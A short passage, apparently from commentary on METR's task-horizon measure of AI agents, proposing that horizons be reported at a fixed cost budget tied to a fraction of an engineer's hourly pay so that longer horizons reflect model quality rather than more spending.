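METR could also help buyers by reporting the horizon at a fixed fraction of human pay. An agent limited to a tenth of the $120-an-hour engineer's cost could spend $12 on a one-hour task and $96 on an eight-hour one. Its horizon at that price would be the task length at which it succeeded half the time. Without such a limit, a longer horizon may reflect a better model or just more spending.
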